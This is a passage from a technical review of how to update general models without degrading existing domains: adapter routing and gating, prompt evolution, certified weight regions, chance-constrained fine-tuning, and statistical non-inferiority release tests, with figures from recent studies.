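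The harm from choosing the wrong adapter also depends on which other adapters are available. Cassano, Brzozowski and colleagues (2026) tested a router in *Semantic Adapter Routing with Fine-Tuning Task Embeddings*. It compared each request's embedding with averages of each adapter's training inputs and picked the nearest adapter. Across 23 tasks, it chose the matching adapter 85% of the time. On Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy was 0.22 without adapters, 0.56 with the matching adapter and 0.55 with the router.

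Putting these averages into the formula gives l ≈ −0.27, so even the misrouted requests did about 27 points better than with no adapter. Many of the 23 tasks are closely related, such as eight that ask whether one sentence follows from another, and a wrong adapter was often nearly as good as the right one. Only one task scored below the untuned model, by 0.01. An organisation with one adapter for contracts and another for medical notes can't count on a wrong adapter helping. The router also can't choose the general model, so it would apply an adapter even to a request that matches none of them.

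Even perfect routing would not rule out negative transfer, because the matching adapter can perform worse than the untuned model. On Qwen2.5-32B, the matching adapters averaged 0.55 on reasoning tasks, compared with 0.63 for the untuned model. The organisation therefore has to compare each adapter with the untuned model in the adapter's domain before letting the router use it.

### Deciding when not to use an adapter

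Several methods add a gate that can reject the adapter. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) runs the adapted model for one token and measures the entropy of its prediction, which is low when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens. If the entropy is below a threshold, the adapted model answers, and otherwise the base model does. The researchers choose the threshold using separate questions.

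One weakness is that an adapter can be confident and wrong. *PaSM* (2026) makes a similar objection to routers' confidence scores. It uses a router only if held-out data show with statistical confidence that the router beats a fixed fallback, in this case a merged model. The test covers the router's average gain, so individual domains can still do worse than with the fallback.

*When to Adapt* (2026) builds the gate into the adapter. After training on news topics, the gated adapter scored 53.57% on a medical exam, against 53.65% for the base model. An ordinary LoRA adapter with a similar gain on news lowered the score on a set of legal tasks from 71.91% to 61.08%. The gate still opened on some unrelated text, so this design does not guarantee near-zero loss outside the training domain.

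A statistical guarantee is possible, but the easiest way to get one fails. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studies sending inputs from a complex model to a simpler one, which raises the same problem as sending them to an adapter. The goal is for performance to drop by more than a tolerance τ on at most a share α of the inputs sent to the simpler model.

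A safety margin that is large enough for a share 1 − α of all inputs can be too small for the inputs that are routed. Suppose a gate adds such a margin to each input's predicted loss and routes the input only if the total is below τ. The gate then selects the inputs with the lowest predicted losses, including many whose losses were underestimated, so the share of bad losses among routed inputs can be far above α. Across four settings, this share exceeded α in 56 of 116 cases. With a gate calibrated on the routed inputs themselves, it exceeded α in 9, which may be sampling noise. Like any calibration, this requires data that resemble future requests, and new kinds of requests may differ from the calibration data.

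### Changing the instructions instead of the weights

An organisation can also adapt a model by changing its prompt. Mombaerts, Taws and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* to forecast commodity prices, exchange rates and weekly Google searches. They kept the weights of Llama-3.3-70B fixed and gave the model up to about 1,000 words of written guidance.

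A second model wrote the guidance. It read a batch of 16 forecasts, along with the news available at the time and the actual outcomes, and revised the rules. The researchers kept a revision only if it beat the previous version. One rule is to start from a nearly flat path for daily prices, and another is to start from the same weeks of the previous year for searches. Each accepted round cost about $2.

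The weights never change, so deleting the guidance restores the original model exactly, and restoring an earlier version of the guidance undoes an update. Comparing two versions line by line shows which rules are new. These properties don't limit how much harm a new rule can do while it is in use, and the first guidance did cause harm. The table gives errors relative to a simple seasonal forecast's typical error, so lower is better.

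| Forecaster | Commodities | Currencies | Searches | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without guidance | 0.802 | 1.178 | 1.274 | 1.043 |
| Llama with guidance | 0.399 | 0.864 | 1.422 | 0.776 |

The guidance cut the overall error by a quarter but made search forecasts 12% worse. The researchers had developed it on 2024 data, and search behaviour had changed by the 2025–26 test. Revising the guidance with recent search data improved the search forecasts but slightly worsened those for commodities and currencies, even though the original guidance has separate sections for daily and weekly series. Using the revised guidance for searches and the original for the other two domains gave the best overall score, 0.760.

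The repair helped less than it appears to. The overall errors are consistent with a test set in which about 40% of the cases are searches, so the fall from 0.776 to 0.760 implies a search error of about 1.35, still worse than the 1.274 of Llama with no guidance. Dropping the guidance for searches altogether would have given an overall error of about 0.74. This would have been harder to know before seeing the test results, but it shows why a team choosing between versions should include the unchanged model as an option.

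The researchers could see which rules had changed, but they needed scores to learn that the new rules hurt commodities and currencies. Gains on the data used to select the guidance were misleading, at two to three times the size of those on data the loop never used. The study covers one such update, so there is no evidence yet on what happens after ten updates.

### A trainable part beside frozen features

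The methods so far protect domains other than the one being tuned. REFINE, a method from Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, protects the tuned domain itself. It takes the internal features f(x) that a frozen pre-trained network computes for an input x, and trains a small new network h on the raw input. The prediction combines the two:

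prediction = u·h(x) + v·f(x)

where training sets the number u, the list of weights v and the network h. If the old features are useless for the new domain, training can set v to zero and learn from scratch through h. If they are all it needs, training can set u to zero, which leaves a linear probe (a single linear layer on the frozen features). In between, h only has to learn what the old features miss, called the residual.

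It is not enough that the combined model could imitate either alternative, because a more flexible model can also overfit more. The theorem of Xu and colleagues shows that the extra flexibility costs little. With n training examples, p frozen features, d input dimensions and a residual of smoothness β, the expected error beyond unavoidable noise is of order

n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + p/n

up to logarithmic factors. The first part is the usual rate for learning a smooth function from scratch, and it shrinks when the old features already explain most of the target. The second part is the cost of fitting v.

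A corollary gives the guarantee against negative transfer. Among targets that some linear probe approximates to within a fixed distance, REFINE's worst expected error is no larger than the worst error of training from scratch or of the linear probe, whichever is smaller, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The proof assumes squared error, random noise of a fixed size, a smooth target, a network h of the right size for the data, and training that finds the best possible fit. It also leaves a good deal of room for harm:

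- A constant factor can be 2 or 10. If training from scratch has an error of 0.010, an error of 0.020 for REFINE could satisfy the theorem, and a company would call that negative transfer.
- The comparison is between worst cases, so the linear probe can still win on a particular target.
- The rate means little for inputs with many dimensions. With β close to 2, halving the first part takes about four times as many examples when d = 4, and about 67 million times as many when d = 100.

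Neither of the theorem's baselines is the unmodified general model, so a company can't use the theorem to find out whether tuning improves on the model it already has. The theorem also doesn't cover other domains. Because the pre-trained network is frozen, requests from those domains can still use it, but only if a router keeps them away from the new part.

The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, in five of the experiments. For the last row, the researchers replaced 80% of the pre-training labels with wrong ones.

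| Pre-training data → target | From scratch | Linear probe | LoRA | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 (photos) | 56.6 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL (photos) | 48.7 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.4 |
| USPS → MNIST (digits) | 62.1 | 67.0 | 64.8 | 70.0 |
| Book → kitchen reviews | 71.7 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels → CIFAR-10 | 56.6 | 19.5 | 22.9 | 56.6 |

REFINE was the safest way to reuse the old features. In the last row, the linear probe and LoRA scored more than 30 points below training from scratch, while REFINE did not score below it. But in the first row, REFINE scored 2.2 points below training from scratch, about six times the standard deviation between runs. This is negative transfer by the paper's definition, and the theorem does not rule it out. These results all come from small networks.

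### A certified region of weights

The curvature argument from the theory section suggests that small changes in the right directions do little harm. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a proof. Before any update, the method computes a region around the current weights in which every model meets a required score on the old task. Later training can use any data and any algorithm, as long as the final weights are in the region.

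Let φ measure error on the old task, for example as one minus accuracy, and let δ be the highest acceptable average error. An update method is δ-safe if the updated model's expected φ is at most δ for every new dataset, including one chosen by an attacker. Leaving the model unchanged is δ-safe if it already meets this limit. The challenge is to find a safe region large enough for the model to learn something.

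Searching over regions of every shape is intractable, so the researchers mostly use boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit. Suppose a classifier marks a ticket as urgent when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, with w₁ = 1.0 and w₂ = −0.5. The box allows w₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and w₂ between −0.6 and −0.4. For an urgent ticket with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the lowest result is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, so every model in the box gets it right. For another urgent ticket with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.6, the current result is 0.2 but the lowest is −0.06, so the ticket can't be certified. If 87 of 100 tickets can be certified, every model in the box gets at least those 87 right.

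If training then proposes w₁ = 1.3, the method projects the update into the box by setting w₁ to 1.1. To find a good box, the researchers widen it step by step, adding a penalty whenever the certified score falls below the requirement. They then check the result against the true accuracy.

With several old tasks, the model's weights have to stay in the overlap of the tasks' boxes. If w₁ must be between 0.9 and 1.1 for contracts and between 1.05 and 1.4 for tickets, only 1.05 to 1.1 remains. The overlap always contains the current weights, but each new task can shrink the overlap and never enlarge it, so the model becomes harder to update. If the researchers have stored some data from the old tasks, they can instead compute a new region around the latest weights.

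The score on a finite sample is an estimate, so the certificate needs a safety margin. For accuracy and a 5% chance of error, the margin is √(log(20)/(2N)) for N examples, which is 3.9 points for 1,000 examples and 12.2 points for 100. To guarantee a loss of at most one point from the measured accuracy, a team would need about 15,000 examples for the margin alone, and more for the box to have any width. The examples must also not be used to choose the box.

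The guarantee is relative to the threshold, not to the current model's performance. If the model now scores 90% on tickets and the threshold is 80%, the guarantee allows a loss of ten points. It covers the average over the task, so performance on a small group of tickets can get much worse. It doesn't cover domains for which nobody computed a region.

The tests were small. One used a network with two convolutional layers and one other layer to recognise handwritten digits. Another changed only the last part of an 18-layer image network. For text, the researchers trained one linear layer on embeddings from commercial and open models, first to detect toxic comments in one dataset and then in five others. They did not certify the weights of a language model itself. The certified minimum on the first dataset was well above zero, and accuracy on the other five was sometimes slightly lower than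 with an unconstrained method.

Depth is the main obstacle. The method tracks each neuron's range separately and ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose a value between 0.9 and 1.1 passes through two neurons unchanged and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method calculates a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and in a deep network the method may allow almost no change to the early layers. *SafeAdapt* (2026), which applies the same kind of region to reinforcement learning, has the same problem and suggests methods that calculate tighter ranges but need more computation. *InTAct* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by restricting the neurons' activations one layer at a time instead of bounding the whole network at once.

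The guarantee lowers accuracy on new tasks. In the hardest digit test, the model learned two digits at a time and had to tell apart all the digits seen so far. With an ordinary box, it scored only 20% on the second pair. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first pair raised this to 39%, with large differences between runs. The best result, 73%, required using examples from the second pair to compute the box, so that it could be wider for the weights the new task needed to change. A team that knows which domain comes next could do the same, but the guarantee is appealing because it holds for updates nobody has planned yet.

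### Limiting how many examples get worse

A limit on an average can hide serious damage to a small group of examples. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove this with a simple construction in *Beyond Average Safety*. Suppose a team allows the average loss on its protected examples to rise by at most 0.1 and considers a rise of more than 1.0 on any single example unacceptable. If the loss rises by 2.0 on 5% of the examples and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by exactly 0.1, so the update passes despite the unacceptable increases.

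One paper limits the share of protected examples that fine-tuning damages. For each protected example, let Δ be the increase in its loss relative to the model before fine-tuning. At most a share α of the examples may have Δ above a tolerance τ. The paper calls this a chance constraint and sets α = 0.05 and τ = 0.1. It uses the constraint to protect safe answers to harmful requests, but the same method could protect any domain with stored examples.

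Counting examples gives no gradient to train on, since each one is either over the tolerance or not. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a ramp,

max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0)

which is never lower than the count. An example that hasn't changed adds 0, one with Δ = 0.05 adds 0.5, and one with Δ = 0.1 adds 1. If the average of the ramp stays below α, so does the true share. The ramp is stricter than the original limit, because it keeps rising. Among 100 examples the budget is 5, and a single example with Δ = 0.6 adds 6. The constraint would reject that update even though only 1% of the examples got worse.

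At each step, the method computes the normal training direction and checks whether it would push the ramp's average over the limit too quickly. If so, the method makes the smallest correction that respects the limit; otherwise the step goes ahead unchanged. With exact gradients and very small steps, a model that starts within the limit stays there. Real training estimates the gradients from small batches, and the noise can carry the model over the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety buffer, which reduces such violations but doesn't rule them out. The guarantee also covers only the model's loss on the fixed answers in the stored examples, not the answers it would write itself.

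To test the method under harsh conditions, they trained three models on 5,000 safe responses and then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, half of which were harmful. The method worked well on two easy classification tasks. Qwen3.5-4B reached 95.7% accuracy on film-review sentiment and gave harmful responses to 34.0% of 700 test prompts, compared with 97.3% and 54.6% under plain tuning.

School mathematics was harder. The table gives the share of harmful responses and the accuracy on 200 mathematics questions, both in per cent.

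| Model and measure | Original | After safety training | Plain tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, harmful | 43.0 | 35.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics | 28.0 | 17.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, harmful | 43.4 | 54.6 | 68.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, mathematics | 38.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | 55.3 | 78.6 | 89.4 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 18.5 | 17.5 | 35.5 | 26.8 |

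The constraint kept harmful responses close to their level after safety training in all three models, as intended. Because it preserves the behavior of the model it starts from, it also preserved the damage in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama, which safety training had made more harmful than the originals. In mathematics, all three models scored higher than their safety-trained versions, but both Qwen models still scored below the originals. The gap for the 4B model is too small to be meaningful with 200 questions. On that model, the constraint also lost most of the 46-point gain from plain tuning.

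The extra gradient roughly doubles the time per training step. For a model with many domains, the larger difficulty is that a single limit on all the protected examples can be met even when one domain is damaged, just as a limit on the mean can be met even when one example is damaged. If T-Tech protected an equal number of examples from each of 200 applications, a 5% allowance would let every example from ten of them get worse. A separate limit for each application would prevent this. But the simple formula for the correction works for only one constraint, so the method would need a gradient for every application and would have to solve a small optimisation problem at each step.

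## Guarantees from testing every domain before release

A certified region of weights restricts training. A team can instead train however it likes and get its guarantee from testing before release. The team releases the new model only if it passes a test in every domain, and otherwise keeps the incumbent, the model now in use. This works for a network of any size and any kind of update, because the test uses only the models' scores, but it takes a great deal of test data.

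### One candidate, one test

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, set out the procedure in full:

1. The team stores an exact copy of the incumbent. It writes down the domains, how it will score them, the largest loss it will accept in each (the tolerance) and the accepted chance of a wrong release, here 5%.
2. On development data, it trains and compares as many candidates as it likes, then freezes one.
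3. It runs the frozen candidate and the incumbent on the same fresh examples from every domain and records the difference in score on each example.
4. It releases the candidate only if a statistical test in every domain shows that the loss is within the tolerance. Otherwise the incumbent stays and the attempt is over. A repaired candidate needs new test data.

If a model's true average score in any listed domain has fallen by more than that domain's tolerance, the procedure releases the model at most 5% of the time.

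Testing the current and updated models on the same examples removes much of the noise from the comparison, since a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. In one illustration, the current model's score had a standard deviation of 0.20 across examples, and the change due to the update had a standard deviation of only 0.02. Testing the models on separate sets of examples would have made the variance of the measured difference 201 times larger.

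The incumbent needs no test, because its difference from itself is zero. But language models often sample their answers at random, so two runs of the same weights can score differently. The team should therefore store the incumbent's answers and reuse them.

### Detecting harm and ruling it out

A rule that is much easier to pass is to release the update unless the data show a significant drop. Suppose the measured change is D̂, with standard error σ. The "no harm detected" rule releases the update if

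D̂ + 1.645σ ≥ −ε

whereas a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the loss is within the tolerance, releases it if

D̂ − 1.645σ ≥ −ε

With less data, σ is larger, which makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. Suppose an update's true effect is to reduce performance on a domain by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and σ is 0.10. The update passes the "no harm detected" rule 56% of the time and the non-inferiority test 0.08% of the time.

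Zhang and colleagues compared the rules in a simulation with a tolerance of 0.02 and 512 examples per domain. One domain lost 0.022, just over the tolerance, and all the others gained 0.08. The table shows the percentage of 20,000 trials in which each rule allowed this update to be released.

| Rule | 1 domain | 8 domains | 32 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss within the tolerance | 41.2 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
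| No harm detected | 92.7 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| Non-inferiority test in every domain | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The "no harm detected" rule becomes more likely to miss harm as the number of domains grows, because it corrects for false alarms. With 32 domains, it divides the 5% significance threshold by 32, so detecting harm in any one domain takes much stronger evidence.

Releasing this update would do little damage, because its loss of 0.022 barely exceeds the permitted 0.020. But by a normal approximation, the same rule with 32 domains would miss a loss of 0.046, more than twice the tolerance, about half the time.

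### Many domains and many candidates

The non-inferiority test uses the full 5% significance level in each domain, however many domains there are. To see why, suppose the update does too much harm to support tickets. The team can release it only if it passes the test in every domain, including tickets, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the ticket test. Results in the other domains can only block the release, so they can't raise the chance of releasing a harmful update. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

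More domains make it harder for a good update to pass, because each domain is another chance to fail. The next table comes from the same simulation, but with an update that raises the score in every domain by 0.01. It shows the percentage of runs in which the update was released, first when each domain is tested at the full 5% level and then when the 5% is divided by the number of domains.

| Examples per domain | Domains | Full 5% in each | 5% divided |
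|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| 512 | 8 | 69.4 | 15.7 |
| 512 | 32 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

With 512 examples and 32 domains, the correct test still rejects three out of four good updates, and the unnecessary correction would reject all of them. Good updates are more likely to pass when scores in different domains rise and fall together. With fully shared randomness across the 32 domains, 96% passed.

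Candidates differ from domains because a release needs only one candidate to pass, so testing more of them raises the risk of releasing a harmful model. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful, with 2,048 test examples. When they tested each at the 5% significance level and released any that passed, at least one harmful model passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the significance level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated candidates were independent, but 100 checkpoints from one training run would make similar mistakes, so the risk would probably grow more slowly with the number of candidates.

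A team can avoid the correction by choosing a single candidate on development data. It can also order the candidates in advance, test them one by one at the 5% level and stop at the first failure. It can't then adjust a rejected model and retest it on the same examples, because each adjusted model is another candidate.

### How many examples it takes

The simplest version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about the score differences except their range. For this version, Zhang and colleagues give a number of examples per domain that is always enough:

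n ≥ (W² / 2γ²) · (√log(1/α) + √log(K/β))²

W is the width of the range of the differences, which is 2 for scores from 0 to 1 because the differences can run from −1 to 1. The margin γ is the distance between the true change and the limit. With a tolerance of 0.02, γ is 0.02 for an update that leaves a domain unchanged and 0.05 for one that improves it by 0.03. α is the accepted chance of a wrong release, β is the accepted chance of rejecting a good update, and K is the number of domains.

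With ten domains, a margin of 0.02, α = 0.05 and β = 0.2 (80% power), the first factor is 4 / (2 × 0.0004) = 5,000 and the second is (1.731 + 1.978)², or about 13.75. Each domain therefore needs 68,772 examples, for a total of nearly 700,000 across the ten domains. With a margin of 0.05, the first factor falls to 800 and each domain needs 11,004.

The number of examples needed per domain grows only logarithmically with the number of domains. T-Tech has 200 applications. For that many domains, the formula gives about 95,000 examples per domain at the smaller margin, or 19 million in total, but most of T-Tech's applications have little traffic.

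Tests that use the variance of the difference between the two models' scores can need far fewer examples. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the models give different answers to only 10% of a domain's questions. The variance of the difference is then at most 0.1, while Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of up to 1. By a normal approximation, about 3,400 examples per domain would be enough at a margin of 0.02, and about 550 at 0.05, but this is not a strict guarantee for small samples.

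When both models give the same answer, nobody needs to check whether it is right. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses this to save human labels. Both models process unlabelled traffic, and people label only a sample of the cases where the answers differ. In the example above, 3,400 questions would need at most about 340 labels. If the models disagree rarely enough, the update passes with no labels, because it would stay within the tolerance even if every disagreement were a mistake. The method also gives a separate verdict for each domain.

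A team can also label one example at a time and stop as soon as the result is clear, but not with an ordinary fixed-size test. Repeating such a test as labels arrive, and stopping at the first pass, raises the error rate above 5%. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a test that works like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, and each label multiplies it by some factor. If the update is harmful, these factors don't increase the stake on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the team continues. Reaching 20 therefore counts as evidence that the update is acceptable.

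Their method also uses a language model as a judge, to predict the outcome for each question and choose which ones people should label. The usual strategy is to label the questions with uncertain predictions. But one confident mistake can count heavily against an update, so the test has to bet cautiously if people rarely check confident predictions. The usual strategy needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Zhou and colleagues also check some of the confident predictions, and needed fewer labels than the other methods in simulations and on two real datasets. Their method tests one pool of questions, so a team would have to run it separately in each domain.

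Zhang and colleagues certified no updates on real data. They trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, treating each digit as a domain, and then continued training on only the digits 0 to 4. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0%. The candidate updates were blends of the old and new weights, and the best averaged about 95%. The test set had only 35 to 37 images per digit, so the margin of error was about 41 percentage points. To pass, a digit's accuracy would have had to rise by about 38 points, which is impossible when it already exceeds 90%. The procedure returned the incumbent in all five runs. It did the same in five more runs in which the extra training covered all ten digits, although the blends were slightly more accurate than the incumbent.

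In a simulation with eight domains, some updates did pass. The full update exceeded the tolerance in one domain, so the candidates were again blends. With 2,048 examples per domain, the released models kept 11% of the full update's average gain when one blending weight applied to the whole model, and 42% when two parts of the model had separate weights. The simulation was designed to favour separate weights.

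### Drift over many releases

Losses that are harmless in one release can add up over many. If each new model may score one point below the previous one, ten releases can lose ten points without failing a test. Requiring every model to score within one point of the original limits the total loss to one point, provided the tests are right. Pioneer Agent allows two regressions per round, which can add up in the same way.

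Comparing each update only with the original model doesn't protect later improvements. Suppose a domain starts at 80 and an update raises it to 88. With a tolerance of one point, later updates can lower the score to 79 and still pass.

| Each update's baseline | Score after the ten updates |
|---|---|
| The previous version | 78 |
| The original version | 79 |
| Every version released so far | 87 |

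Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated all three rules for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. An update passed if neither sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) nor specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell by more than 0.05, and at least one of them improved. Each proposed update was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. When each update was compared with the latest approved version, both measures ended well below where they started. Drug researchers already knew this problem as bio-creep, in which each new drug is shown to be not much worse than the last, until the newest is much worse than the first.

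When the proposals alternately improved and got worse, performance fluctuated erratically if the initial model was the only baseline. Comparing each proposal with every version approved so far kept drift under control in both cases. This rule is stricter, however, and comparing with the latest version gave the best average performance when the proposals alternated.

The chance of a wrong release also grows with each update. If ten successive updates were just over the limit and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one wrong release would be about 40%. To keep the total chance at or below 5%, a team planning ten releases can allow 0.5% for each. By the formula above, this raises the requirement from about 69,000 examples per domain to about 92,000, and each release needs new examples.

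### The gates in ESCROW and Safin-1.5

Two recent systems have a release test, or gate, that checks several abilities separately. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the bank BMO Financial Group for an agent that audits the documents in mortgage applications. The system revises the agent's written instructions without changing the model's weights. *Safin-1.5* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a model that goes through repeated rounds of safety training.

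| | ESCROW | Safin-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What must improve | Nothing, though a separate step compares accuracy and cost | Resistance to attacks |
| What must not get much worse | Pass rate in each of three categories of case | Answering harmless requests, and following instructions |
| Baseline for the losses | The version at the start of the run | The initial model |
| Tolerance | 5% of the baseline pass rate | A fixed number of points |
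| If no update passes | The starting version stays | The current model stays and training stops |

Both gates use baselines chosen to prevent drift. Shu and colleagues point out that if each revision could be 5% worse than the one before, the minimum would shrink to 0.95^t of the original after t revisions. But their baseline is fixed only within a run. Each new run starts from the result of the last one, so four runs could in principle reduce a category's pass rate to 81% of its original value.

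Part of this gap closes when each new revision must also pass the gate on a sample from a growing pool of cases that earlier runs solved. When the researchers replayed four successive 15-day periods of real feedback, the pass rate on past cases fell from 0.857 to 0.70 without the pool but stayed near 0.84 with it. On new cases the pool made a difference of only 0.033, which could be chance.

Both gates compare measured scores directly without accounting for sampling error, like the rule that released the harmful update in about 41% of the simulated trials. In one ESCROW run, the gate rejected four of nine revisions, each of which had a good total score but a loss in one category. That run used 40 current cases in three categories, plus a sample of older ones. One current case could change its category's pass rate by about seven points, so some of the rejections may have been due to noise.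 The final pass rate on 210 test cases was 0.762 with the normal gate and 0.743 with the tolerance set so high that no revision could fail, a difference well within the margin of error.

Safin-1.5's measured losses depend heavily on the baseline. It answered 1.6 points fewer harmless requests than the previous release, Safin-1, and followed instructions 1.5 points better. But its safety training began from an intermediate model that was better than Safin-1 at both. Compared with that model, Safin-1.5 answered 8.4 points fewer harmless requests (86.8% against 95.2%) and followed instructions 5.5 points worse (87.1% against 92.6%). Either the tolerance was wide or the development data understated the losses. The gated process did limit the damage, since an ungated version trained with one standard safety method fell to 72.5% on instruction following.

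### When a gate pays off

A gate that rejects almost everything prevents harm but also loses most of the improvements. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, put the trade-off into a formula. Let π be the share of proposed updates that are good, G their average gain and L the average loss from the others. A gate accepts a share a of the good updates and a share b of the harmful ones. The expected change is positive if

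πaG > (1 − π)bL

The next table uses invented numbers, with a gain of 2 points and a loss of 4. The strict gate's acceptance rates are close to those of the non-inferiority test with 32 domains and 512 examples. The last two columns show the expected change in points per proposed update.

| Gate | Good updates accepted | Harmful updates accepted | Half are good | 90% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
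| None | 100% | 100% | −1.00 | +1.40 |
| Lenient | 90% | 20% | +0.50 | +1.54 |
| Strict | 24% | 3% | +0.18 | +0.42 |

The strict gate is always safer, but the lenient one has the higher expected gain in both cases. If nearly all proposals are good, even having no gate gives a higher expected gain than the strict one. But the formula averages over updates and domains, so it doesn't apply to a company that has promised each group of users that their results won't get worse.

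The 5% guarantee does not limit the share of released updates that are harmful. If only 100 of 1,000 proposals are good, then at the same rates the strict gate would release 24 good updates and 27 harmful ones. More than half of the released updates would be harmful, even though the gate stops 97% of harmful proposals.

Adding a second test helps only if it catches harmful updates that the first misses. If each test passes 20% of harmful updates, requiring an update to pass both lets through 4% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when both miss the same updates.

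Cheng and colleagues compared strict and lenient gates on a coding agent that writes short instructions for itself as it repairs programs. The strict gate accepted an update only if the 95% lower confidence bound on the change in score was above zero for the current kind of task and no lower than minus two points for earlier kinds. When each instruction applied only to its own kind of task, the strict gate accepted 63 updates over 27 runs, none of them harmful, and the agent finished with a score of 0.862. A lenient gate accepted 287 updates, 11 of them harmful, and the agent scored 0.953. When every instruction applied to all tasks, the lenient gates did worse than the strict one. In the formula, limiting where an update applies makes L smaller, so a team can tolerate more harmful updates.

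### When the worst domain seems to improve

A team that cares about every domain may track the lowest domain score and pick the candidate that raises it most. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) studied gains in the lowest score for prompts rather than fine-tuned models, but the statistics are the same for both. They compared many prompts with an initial one on three classification tasks whose test data fall into groups.

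For one task, judging whether online comments about eight identity groups are toxic, the best of 36 prompts raised the lowest group score by 1.9 points. To estimate how large the best gain would look if no prompt were truly better, the researchers resampled the test comments 4,000 times. Each time, they subtracted each prompt's measured gain from its resampled gain and recorded the largest difference. These differences averaged 2.7 points, so the 1.9-point gain is no evidence of improvement.

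The lowest score can also understate a real gain. On a task in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the weakest language, by a significant 6.1 points. German then had the lowest score after a small drop that could be chance, so the lowest score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. A team should therefore also report the gain in the domain that was weakest at the start.

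The number of groups matters too. On the third task, 17 of 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the initial prompt on the whole test. When the same answers were divided at random into ten groups and the lowest group scores were compared, none of the 17 gains was still significant. Each group had a tenth of the data, so the margins of error were about three times as wide.

Four prompts significantly improved results for the weakest group on the model used to select them, but none of these gains carried over to either of two other models. In three of the eight comparisons on those models, the prompt made the group's results significantly worse. A company that tunes prompts for one general model and later replaces it would need to test every domain again.

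### What a passed test leaves open

The guarantee covers only the domains that are tested. In another of the coding experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the gate accepted one instruction in each of eight runs, when the agent had been given only one kind of task. Six of the eight instructions lowered the average score over all nine kinds. The instructions raised the score on their own kind of task by 0.40 on average, but lowered it on another by 0.46. In Safin-1.5, the gate did not check general knowledge, and the score on MMLU-Pro fell from 79.2% to 76.8% during safety training.

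The guarantee covers only data like the test data. If customers start asking about a new product, last month's tickets no longer represent the domain. The test examples also have to be independent. Ten questions about one contract provide less evidence than ten questions about ten contracts. Repeating a test designed to be run once isn't a reliable way to detect later problems, because repeated checks will eventually produce a false alarm by chance. The monitor in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), designed for systems that answer from retrieved documents, keeps its false-alarm rate no matter how often the operator checks, and still works when the model changes.

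Finally, a domain can pass a test of average accuracy despite many negative flips, which are questions the model answered correctly before tuning and incorrectly after. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tuned a Qwen model on medical questions and tested it on multiple-choice questions from other domains. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong, which means that about 3.3% went from right to wrong and 4.4% the other way.

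Flips are hard to predict. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five updates of open models. On one set of programming problems, each old model had solved between 121 and 296, and its successor failed on 17 to 40 of those. No signal worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while on harder mathematics and code, measures of how much the two models' predictions differed often helped as well. Sheng and Lu suggest sending the riskiest requests back to the old model, which requires keeping both models running.

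Usama and Qadir propose a stricter check. Before training, the team declares which inputs the update should affect. After training, it runs the original and updated models on unlabelled traffic and counts every changed decision outside that region, whether the change is good or bad. With ordinary LoRA tuning, only 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared region. Training the model to repeat the original model's decisions on unlabelled prompts reduced the changes outside the region by a factor of three to seven. A few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled examples were then enough to certify that many of these updates changed at most 5% of decisions outside the region. The check did not work for open-ended chat, where grouping requests differently was enough to change the substance of 11% to 21% of the original model's responses.
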